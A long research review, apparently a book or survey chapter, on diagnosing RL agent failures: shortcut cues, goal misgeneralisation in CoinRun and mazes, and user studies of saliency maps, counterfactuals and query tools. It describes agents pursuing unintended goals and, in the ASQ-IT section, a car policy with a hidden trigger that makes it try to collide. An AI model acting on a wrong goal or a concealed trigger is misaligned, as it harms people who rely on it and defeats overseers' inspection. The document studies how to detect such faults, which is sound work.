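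Replaying the failures with these labels usually revealed the cause. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted right as if the saw had gone, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on dropped below the edge of the image. A third failure had more to do with control. The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Bad luck also contributed, because the agent draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities.

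The researchers also searched for moments when events turned out very differently from the agent's forecast. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point it fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's play.

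These were new levels of a familiar kind, so the failures are milder than the robot's trouble with the lamp. But they show how a capability failure can start when the network misses or wrongly detects an object.

To check the labels, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature and ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent relied on the feature. But it must also have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the unedited agent failed in 32.20 per cent of levels when the saws were invisible.

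The coin was harder to interpret because, although a coin in view normally raised the value estimate, every level also ended with long walls. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of a level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Both combinations give the right estimate in training, so a strong positive score for the coin is not enough to predict what the agent would do if the coin were elsewhere.

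The researchers also noticed that features were recognisable only when the agent had trained on many different levels. They varied the number of levels and trained two agents for each number, and two people judged how many of eight features made sense. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
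| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The researchers' "diversity hypothesis", which they call highly unproven, proposes that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training scenes are varied enough. For one of the 100-level agents, one judge rated 52.5 per cent of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent, though the judges could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on. If the hypothesis is right, the agents most likely to fail in new scenes would also be the hardest to explain.

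### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

The Breakout agents of Beylier and colleagues failed after a much smaller change. When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents, with about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played on. The measure was the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}},$$

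averaged over ten episodes. An agent that falls from 200 points to 10 has a $\Delta r$ of −0.95.

This number doesn't directly show whether the agents lost competence or changed goals. But in Breakout, an agent that keeps returning the ball will break bricks and score points, whatever its goal. A reward close to zero therefore suggests that the DQN agents could no longer return the ball, which makes this a capability failure.

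The failure occurred when the unfamiliar pixels belonged to an object with a large influence on the network. An unfamiliar image alone was not enough, since recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks did no harm. The standard software for these games converts each frame to greyscale, so an agent that receives such frames would register only a change in brightness.

The agents' behaviour during training shows that a high score does not rule out fragility. In all four groups, attention to the bricks first fell as attention to the ball and paddle rose, but in DQN and QR-DQN attention to the bricks later rose again. DQN's score had stalled at about 200 when this happened, half of what the other algorithms reached, but QR-DQN became just as fragile with a score of about 400.

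### Easier games that agents fail

An agent may score low in a changed game only because the game has become harder. HackAtari avoids this problem by making many games easier. Delfosse and colleagues introduced it with 50 variations of 16 games, and the version that Blüml and colleagues used has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one variation of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, all the cars stand still. A variation of Kangaroo deactivates the deadly monkeys and coconuts. In a variation of Frostbite, the floating ice blocks line up and stop moving.

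Blüml and colleagues tested image-based agents trained with six algorithms (DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA) and several kinds of object-centric agent, which work from the objects in a scene instead of the full image. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. Every type of agent scored lower on a set of about 30 variations of 17 games than on the originals. IMPALA lost the least among the image-based agents and still scored above expert humans on average. However, its score fell by more than half on 10 of a narrower set of 15 variations.

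For comparison, people recruited online each practised one of those 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bankheist and fell clearly in Ms Pacman, where the variation changes the maze.

Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent that had learned the right skills would keep its score when the task becomes easier, so an agent that fails must have relied on a shortcut. The human results support the premise that most of the variations are easier, but less strongly than they seem to, because everybody played the variation last, after more practice. People can also keep learning while they play, whereas a trained agent's policy stays fixed. The researchers chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did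 badly on them, so 10 out of 15 does not estimate how often IMPALA would fail on easier games in general.

The inference from failure to a shortcut is weaker. A hypothetical Freeway agent might step forward only when the next car is moving away. This rule uses no spurious cue, because it depends on the cars, which do cause collisions. But when the cars stop, none moves away, and the chicken waits at the kerb for the whole game. The argument holds almost by definition if "shortcut" means any rule that works only in training, but failure on an easier game is not enough to show that an agent relies on a cue unrelated to the task. The Pong test with a stationary opponent was more convincing because the researchers had identified the cue before breaking its link with the ball.

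### Could unfamiliar images be the whole explanation?

An agent might have learned the right strategy but fail only because its network cannot process the new picture. This could explain the failures with the recoloured bricks and with the robot under the orange lamp.

The object-centric agents partly test whether trouble with reading pixels explains the failures, because they receive a list of objects. Changing an object's colour hardly affected them, as one would expect if unfamiliar colours disrupt image processing. But they lost much of their score in most variations that changed how a game works, which trouble with reading pixels cannot explain. The SCoBots, which decide from named relations between objects, did best, with losses below 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games.

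This does not rule out disrupted perception in the image-based agents, which are different networks. The rival explanation also applies more broadly, to any network that has to act on inputs it never received in training. A list in which every car has a speed of zero may be as unfamiliar to an object-centric agent as a strange colour is to an image-based one.

For a single agent, engineers could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the network still locates the objects in the new scene. If it does, the fault is in how the policy uses that information. It would also help to change the game's appearance and rules separately, because a failure after a combined change, such as new colours and stationary cars, could have either explanation.

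### The coin at the end of the level

A low score indicates goal misgeneralisation only if the agent remains competent. Langosco and colleagues produced it in CoinRun by placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, in all 100,000 training levels. In the test levels, they placed the coin randomly. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

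Counting collected coins does not fully measure the coin's influence on an agent, since the agent may run into a coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed visible coins somewhat less often than they would have missed invisible ones, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

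Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and reached a different conclusion. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a crude policy that switched at random between three ways of moving right. They think the agent did better because it avoided hazards. In one level, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Making the coin invisible gives a better baseline than the crude policy because it keeps the agent's skill the same, whereas the crude policy also dies more easily.

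Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to collect it in the test, and more variation helped further. Variation helped less when the coin stayed close to its usual place. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area in which the cheese could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

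An agent can also learn a wrong goal from a relevant cue. In another maze, the agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. Some also tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

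Finding the revealing scenes by hand is difficult when nobody knows which wrong goal an agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that searches for them automatically. It uses the agent's regret in a level $\theta$, which is the gap between the best possible value and the value the agent achieves:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A second program looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the fetching robot always drives to the left shelf, its regret is 0 when the red box is there and 1 when the box is on the right (ignoring discounting), so the program would keep putting the box on the right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value for any mixture of the available levels. The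 guarantee covers only levels that the program can generate. In experiments, existing versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The chosen levels could also help with diagnosis, since each one is a scene in which the agent does badly.

Armstrong and colleagues instead use unlabelled images from the new levels to generate two possible goals. A person looks at a high-scoring picture for each goal and chooses one goal, which the agent then trains on. This raised the share of coins collected to 71.70 per cent. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, although Armstrong and colleagues present the problem as solved. Aligned AI, the company that owns the method, has not disclosed how it works.

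### Running through the wall

In training, going right, reaching the wall and reaching the coin all led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level to find out which of the three it had learned. In all 114 trials where it reached the wall, it kept running right, through the wall. But in a typical trial the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training.

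The policy therefore behaved as if its goal were to move right, and the value estimate was highest beside the wall. The researchers also compared the value estimate for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The mismatch is possible because the policy doesn't use the value estimate when choosing actions. The value estimate helps adjust the policy during training, but afterwards the two are just computed separately from the shared part of the network. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent never had a reason to learn to stop at the wall. An engineer who relied on a map or graph of the value estimate would have wrongly predicted every time that the agent would stay there.

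### Agents and devices

Deciding that an agent "behaves as if" it has a goal leaves a lot to the observer's judgement. Langosco and colleagues make the judgement exact by comparing how well two explanations fit a path $\tau$: an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and a device $d$, a policy that reacts to its observations without any goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

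The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each reward and each device. Goal misgeneralisation requires both a low reward and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the policy's paths in the new environment.

As a simplified example, suppose a robot makes ten moves on a grid of 400 squares, and each square is equally likely to be its goal. An agent makes the right move for its goal with a probability of 0.9 and each of the other three moves with a probability of about 0.033. If all ten moves lead towards one square, the path has a probability of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ given that goal, so its average probability over all 400 goals is at least 0.0009. For a device that chooses among the four moves at random, the path has a probability of $0.25^{10}$, or about 0.000001. The path is thus at least 900 times more probable under the agent explanation. If the robot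 wanders so much that no more than five of its moves lead towards any one square, the path's probability under the agent explanation is at most $0.9^5 \times 0.033^5$, about 40 times lower than for the random device.

Langosco and colleagues tested the full definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Their devices reacted only to the type of square in front of them.

| Type of path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
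|---|---|---|---|
| Usual goal reached | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, old place reached | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, mostly random steps | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, new place reached | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path. The calculation distinguishes the wandering path from the other three, but it does not distinguish the robust policy from the one that goes to the old place, because both are goal-directed. Telling those two apart requires the reward.

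The researchers generated these paths with handwritten rules rather than a trained network. The table shows that the definition sorts clear examples correctly, but it doesn't show how the definition would classify an agent that is competent for half of a level and then gets stuck. The result also depends on which devices the comparison allows. If it allowed more complex devices, such as one that stores a long route, fewer paths would count as evidence of a goal.

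Armstrong and colleagues instead define goal misgeneralisation as acting almost like the best policy for some other reward $R'$ in both the old and the new scenes, but almost like the best policy for the intended reward only in the old ones. This definition avoids the comparison with devices, but somebody has to find a suitable $R'$, and an agent that pursues the wrong goal with only moderate skill may not meet the definition.

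### Colour, shape and the random seed

People can easily misdescribe an agent's goal even when it is clearly pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They first noticed that shrinking the original images to the size the agent receives made the line invisible about half of the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze that used pure colours and kept both objects visible.

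An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, the channels contain the following objects:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

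An agent that uses only the green channel will choose a yellow gem over a red line because it can't detect the red line. Observers may call this a preference for yellow. If the line is green instead, the same agent detects both objects and may choose the line, which looks like a preference for shape.

The results broadly fit this account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on textured backgrounds, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. On black backgrounds, a new group of 100 agents split about evenly between a red and a green line. An agent's choice between these two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. The colour channel is therefore an important but partial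 explanation.

The study also separated preference from competence by recording how long each agent took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one about 96. Some agents got lost when the alternative to the gem was a blue line, so those trials were poor evidence of their preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining competent. Testing a few agents would probably have missed it, and explaining one trained agent may reveal little about another from the same program.

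In newer experiments, shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, training some agents on two different goals in succession. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The difference from earlier results may be partly due to the larger images in this study, which may have made shapes easier to detect.

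They also tested whether the choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences. Each object received a score, and the predicted probability of choosing object A over object B was

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the others, so the agents were choosing consistently in the new mazes. But a network that moves towards whatever is brightest in one colour channel would also choose consistently, so consistency doesn't show that an agent represents objects as people do.

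Agents trained on one goal and then a second often stayed attracted to features of the first. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new features. An engineer who examines only the latest training data may therefore miss the cause of an agent's behaviour, which lies in an earlier stage. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its whole training history, without using the finished network.

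### What a map of training scenes could have revealed

Two policies that act identically in training can have different weights, and a saliency map depends on the weights. A map made before a failure can therefore contain evidence that training scores do not. It would have exposed these faults only if they corresponded to places in the image and the map preserved the relevant detail.

The Breakout profiles came from ordinary frames and highlighted the bricks, which was enough to suggest recolouring them. The profiles could not have shown that the agents would fail, because bricks matter in Breakout and a good player might also rely on them heavily. The waiting chicken in Freeway would be harder to detect, because a map would highlight the cars whether the agent avoids them sensibly or depends on their moving away. In CoinRun, the buzzsaw was hidden, so there was nothing in the image to highlight,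 and the researchers found that failure by following the agent from frame to frame.

For the misplaced coin, Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of the value estimate in both training and test levels. The end wall was at least as prominent as the coin in these maps. The researchers acknowledge that the maps alone show only that the wall seems more important, and that the coin might still matter somewhat. Engineers who had such maps before deployment would have had a good reason to move the coin, but they would probably have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. The experiment with a permeable wall disproved that explanation. No object in the image corresponds to "move right", because it is a direction.

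The colour preference might have been visible in training. Langosco and colleagues averaged the gradient over the three colour channels in their maps, which hid the channel each agent used. Separate maps for red, green and blue could have shown that one agent located the yellow line through green and another through red. Engineers would then have known to test a red line, although they would have had to repeat the analysis for every new random seed.

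A readable policy can reveal more than a map. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to cross a small grid with lava to reach a goal. The lava and goal were always in the same places. The agent's policy, a decision tree trained by a method called SYMPOL, solved the task every time, but reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task of reaching the goal. Tests with the goal and lava moved confirmed this. The work calls the fault goal misgeneralisation, but the agent got stuck when the objects moved, so it was probably a capability failure by the definition of Langosco and colleagues. The tree showed in advance that the policy would not transfer, but tests in new scenes were still needed to find out how it would fail.

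## What people detect when they are given explanations

So far, the researchers who made the maps, trees and forecasts have mostly been the ones reading them, and they often knew which fault to look for. An engineer with an unfamiliar agent doesn't. User studies test what such people find, but they use different measures of whether an explanation helps.

### Four abilities

Suppose an engineer studies an explanation of version one of the fetching robot, which has learned to go to the left shelf. She may notice that something is wrong and refuse to approve the robot. She may name the shelf as the cue, or identify the goal as delivering whatever is there. Or she may predict the failure, in which the robot brings the blue box if somebody swaps the boxes.

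A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A messy heat map may make the engineer suspicious even if she doesn't notice the shelf. She may identify the shelf but think it harmless because the boxes are there. She may also know from experience that a robot fails under an orange lamp but not know why.

Her feeling that she understands the robot is a poor measure of all four. People tend to feel they understand when an explanation is easy to follow and fits what they expected. An explanation of a faulty agent can meet both conditions, as the Pong maps did.

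*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends measuring what people can do with an explanation. Researchers can ask them to predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say which change to the scene would alter its choice. Each task has weaknesses. The next action may be easy to guess, and it reveals little about behaviour over hundreds of steps. A question is also useless if the explanation contains the answer, as when researchers show people an altered scene and then ask what alteration would change the action. None of the proposed debugging tasks directly tests whether people can predict when the agent will fail.

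### Noticing a flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two of their Breakout agents, an overfit one trained with useful hint pixels and a control trained with random ones. The students answered questions about the agents, including which had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| What the students watched | Control agent | Overfit agent | Can't tell |
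|---|---|---|---|
| Videos alone | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Videos with saliency maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18, but 13 still chose the overfit agent or could not tell. The conditions also favoured the maps. The cue was conspicuous, and students described it as "the green dots". They were comparing two agents, one of which the researchers had deliberately made to overfit, so they only had to decide which agent's map looked odder. An engineer often has no sound agent for comparison. Every student saw the maps on the second viewing, so some of the change may come from watching the videos twice.

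The students also said which visual information each agent mainly used. Without maps, 67.7 per cent thought that the overfit agent used the ball. With maps, the same percentage, or 21 students, named the hint pixels, but only 18 judged the control agent more robust. So at least three students recognised what the overfit agent relied on without concluding that its strategy was weaker.

Olson and colleagues wanted to give an agent a flaw that people could not find by watching it play, and it took them several attempts. A Space Invaders agent that received only half of the screen played only in that half. An agent that could not detect bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Removing the barriers from the agent's view had no effect, because it learned where they were. Finally, they hid the agent's own ship from it, and after longer training it scored about as well as a normal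 agent. The failed attempts suggest that people can find some serious defects just by watching.

Sixty people without expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied 20 moments from the two games, each beside a counterfactual state. Half the participants saw counterfactual states generated by a neural network, and the other half saw similar frames chosen from 25 million real ones. They then judged the agents again. Olson and colleagues report that the generated states helped people identify the flawed agent more effectively than real frames or no explanation.

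In examples printed in *GANterfactual-RL*, the ship stays in the same place in the altered scenes for the flawed agent but sometimes moves in those for the normal agent. To identify the flawed agent's blind spot, a participant has to compare several scenes, notice that the ship never moves, and infer that its position does not affect the agent.

Participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty, which made the task easier than a real inspection. Olson and colleagues also gave one part of the generator's training twice the usual weight for the flawed agent, to make the changes in its pictures more visible, so the two agents' pictures may have differed for reasons unrelated to the ship. Even so, the task is more informative than the one in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019). Participants there rated their own understanding of an agent before and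 after seeing ten altered scenes, and a higher rating would not show that they could find a fault.

### Judging whether an update helped

People may also miss a fault because they assume that a newer version of an agent is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a small grid world. After each of five rounds, the program chose the pre-trained policy that best matched the corrections. Most participants could then accept or reject the update. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

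The analysis covers 280 people in four groups. One group compared the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, a second on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group received every update automatically. The researchers judged each choice by the policies' average scores on 18 boards. When the update was harmful, the group that saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly in 72.7 per cent of cases, compared with 42.0 per cent for the group that saw the board they had just corrected.

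The lower figure is worse than chance. Solomon and colleagues attribute such errors to a tendency to assume that feedback helps, but the familiar board may also have misled people. In the control group, updates improved the agent's performance on the corrected board in 74 per cent of cases, but improved its average performance across boards in only 65 per cent. So some harmful updates probably looked like improvements on the board participants were watching.

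Satisfaction ratings did not reflect the difference. The averages with the familiar board (4.98) and the most revealing one (4.90) did not differ significantly. People with the familiar board agreed more strongly that the explanation helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). They may have been right about that board while still accepting a policy that was worse elsewhere.

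Choosing a board this way has a drawback for diagnosis, because the program needs the correct reward to calculate which board separates the policies most. Engineers who have that reward can calculate which policy is better without asking anyone. The chosen board can also be unrepresentative. If a new policy scores 1 point lower on 17 boards and 5 points higher on one, it is worse on average, but the program will show the one board where the new policy does better.

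### Cues that nobody has pointed out

In the studies of flawed agents, the researchers' questions implied that the agents differed. A harder test is whether people find a spurious cue without being given a hint. The most direct evidence comes from studies of image classifiers, which label single pictures and do not act, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, worked with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They altered the training pictures so that a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always accompanied one class. To check whether a classifier $f$ had learned to rely on the signal, they added the signal to new pictures and measured

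$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+\text{signal}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $x$ is a picture and $j$ is the class that went with the signal in training. If adding a tag switches 90 out of 100 X-rays to class $j$, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a classifier spurious above 0.85 and normal below 0.1. Because the score comes from an intervention, they knew which classifiers were faulty before they looked at any explanation.

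They then compared the explanations automatically. When they knew the signal and it was clearly visible, gradient-based maps could reveal it, and so could concept activation, which measures how much a classifier depends on a user-specified concept. Both worked less well when the signal was a blurred background. On pictures without the signal, no method could reliably tell a spurious classifier from a normal one. A map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The maps also wrongly suggested that normal classifiers relied on a spurious signal.

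In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. None of the three kinds of explanation helped the uninformed group detect the fault. In the informed group, concept activation helped, but only for visible signals, and the other kinds, including SmoothGrad maps, did not help.

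*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some explanations of finished models may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. It proposes a measure for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. But even when an explanation contains enough information to tell two models apart, a person may not be able to find it.

A map can highlight the left shelf because it is in every picture of the room, but the fetching robot's engineers might not think it suspicious. But they can also watch the robot move, which is impossible with a classifier.

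### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms Pacman agents with different rewards. The first earned 1 point for each dot it ate. The second earned 1 point for each energy pill and each blue ghost it ate. The third earned half a point for every step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to lose a life quickly.

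The researchers recruited 100 people online, and each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Each question showed a scene from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant picked which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

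| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar training scene | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

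Participants did better than guessing for every goal only when they were given videos. With videos, 44 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with nine or fewer with any other explanation. A video shows the agent acting over time, which is close to watching it play. The survey had no group that watched ordinary recordings, so it doesn't show whether choosing a similar scene helps.

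Participants shown reward forecasts did well mainly on the agent that tried to lose a life, where 50.5 per cent of answers were correct. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30 per cent. Such forecasts may therefore help people spot a reward with the wrong sign but do little to show that a reward comes from the wrong object.

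Participants given action descriptions identified the survival agent's goal 46.5 per cent of the time, but this may overstate how much the descriptions helped. They chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers across all agents, and someone guessing "survive" at that rate would be right about 36 per cent of the time for this agent. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe in sensible goals.

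With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Participants most often mistook the dot-eater for a ghost-hunter, the ghost-hunter for the survivor, and the survivor for a ghost-hunter. For the agent that tried to lose a life, 37 of the 100 answers were "eat dots". Readers have to infer which goal would make the highlighted objects important. Towers and colleagues point out that this works only if people and the network rely on the same features for the same goal. If they don't, even an accurate map will lead many readers to the same wrong answer. A highlighted ghost is also compatible with an agent hunting it, fleeing from it or running into it.

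There is some evidence that the maps misled people in a consistent way, but it is not strong. If everyone had guessed, the most popular answer would have been wrong for all four agents about a third of the time ($0.75^4 \approx 0.32$). With 400 answers, 22.5 per cent is also not clearly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The evidence that the maps did not help is stronger.

Participants were overconfident. They felt confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only about a quarter of those were correct. For action descriptions, the 48 answers given with the highest confidence were the least accurate, at 20.8 per cent. A description of one move is easy to understand but can fit all four goals, and participants may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent. They rated these descriptions almost as highly as the videos,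 although they answered correctly about half as often with the descriptions. The reward forecasts had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy.

The best participant identified only nine of 16 goals. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the researchers did not check participants' attention throughout the survey. The agents also sometimes played badly, which can make any goal harder to recognise. Developers with more time might do better, but Towers and colleagues describe the same pattern of poor performance and high confidence in two earlier studies of agents with different rewards. In one, the study for *GANterfactual-RL*, participants had to pick an agent's two most important sources of reward.

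### Finding what triggers a failure

An engineer who knows what triggers a fault can predict when it will happen. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) tested this with 13 graduate students and a simulated car on a multi-lane road. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. A second policy then took over and tried to hit other cars.

Eight students used ASQ-IT, a program that searches recorded driving for clips matching a query. Users specify through menus where the car should be at the start and end of a clip, and what should change or stay the same in between. ASQ-IT turns these choices into a logical formula about the order of events. The other five students used HIGHLIGHTS, which offered 40 clips that an algorithm had ranked by importance. All 13 first practised on a different faulty car by choosing its trigger from four options. Then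 they watched two clips of the car that tried to collide, suggested triggers for this behaviour and used their program to check them.

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. This is weak evidence that ASQ-IT is better, because a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 32 per cent of the time if the two programs were equally good and five of the 13 students succeeded.

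After the first two clips, four of the five students using HIGHLIGHTS had included the correct trigger among their suggestions, compared with two of the eight using ASQ-IT. But three HIGHLIGHTS users later rejected it for a more general answer that was only partly right. They could not request the clips that would have settled the question. One of them said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, because the task was to refute a hypothesis and the clips kept repeating the same behaviour.

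An ASQ-IT user could test the two conditions separately. One student searched for clips with the car in lane 2 above another car, then for clips with the car above another in any lane, and finally tested the lane 2 condition by itself. The results supported the combination of the two conditions. But ASQ-IT can find only scenes already in its recordings, so no query would show the fetching robot's engineers a red box on the right shelf.

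Most students in both groups also adjusted their confidence sensibly as they worked. This is encouraging given the survey results from Towers and colleagues, but 13 people are too few to show that searching for evidence prevents overconfidence.

The students had help that engineers often lack. They knew that the car had a trigger and what the fault looked like, and ASQ-IT's menus listed lanes and relative positions, the terms that described the trigger. The menus would have had no entry for a trigger such as a shadow on the road. The paper's first author interviewed every student during the task, which may have influenced how both groups worked.

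### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a record of an agent's failure into a readable account, but the model may have read about the same environment in training. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 on 91 failures in two well-known environments. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it, and in Lunar Lander, it has to land a spacecraft upright between two markers.

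For Frozen Lake, the models received the last two positions and the last action. For Lunar Lander, they received the last 50 steps, each with the action, the reward and eight numbers describing the craft. In one example, the craft's tilt grows from about 29 to 118 degrees over those steps, and it crashes. Each model explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a prompt that also contained the environment's documentation.

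GPT-5 then graded all the explanations on six qualities, including correctness, helpfulness and conciseness. It judged correctness by comparing each one with an explanation written by a person. The models generally identified the main events, such as falling into a hole or losing control of speed and angle. GPT-5 scored highest on most qualities, with DeepSeek-R1 close behind and Llama 3.2 clearly lower, especially for correctness. Short prompts gave better results overall, mainly because the explanations were more concise and followed the instructions more closely. However, Llama 3.2's explanations were more correct when the prompt included the documentation.

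Suntharamoorthy and colleagues removed every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the order of the numbers to test whether the models relied on the evidence or their memory. The explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, although their scores for helpfulness and conciseness stayed steady or improved. Readers could therefore have preferred the less accurate explanations. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every quality, including correctness. They interpret these results as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drew partly on memorised knowledge, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the evidence.

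The drop in correctness may have another cause, because the name "Lunar Lander" also conveys what the craft is supposed to do, and a person who didn't know that would probably explain the crash less well too. The disguise was also mild, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not have suppressed the models' prior knowledge. A stronger test would change the physics, for instance by making the left engine push the craft the opposite way, so that only explanations drawn from memory would contradict the record.

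The grading adds uncertainty because GPT-5 may favour its own answers. One of the researchers reviewed all the grades and found them mostly reliable, but nobody independently repeated that check. All three models date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

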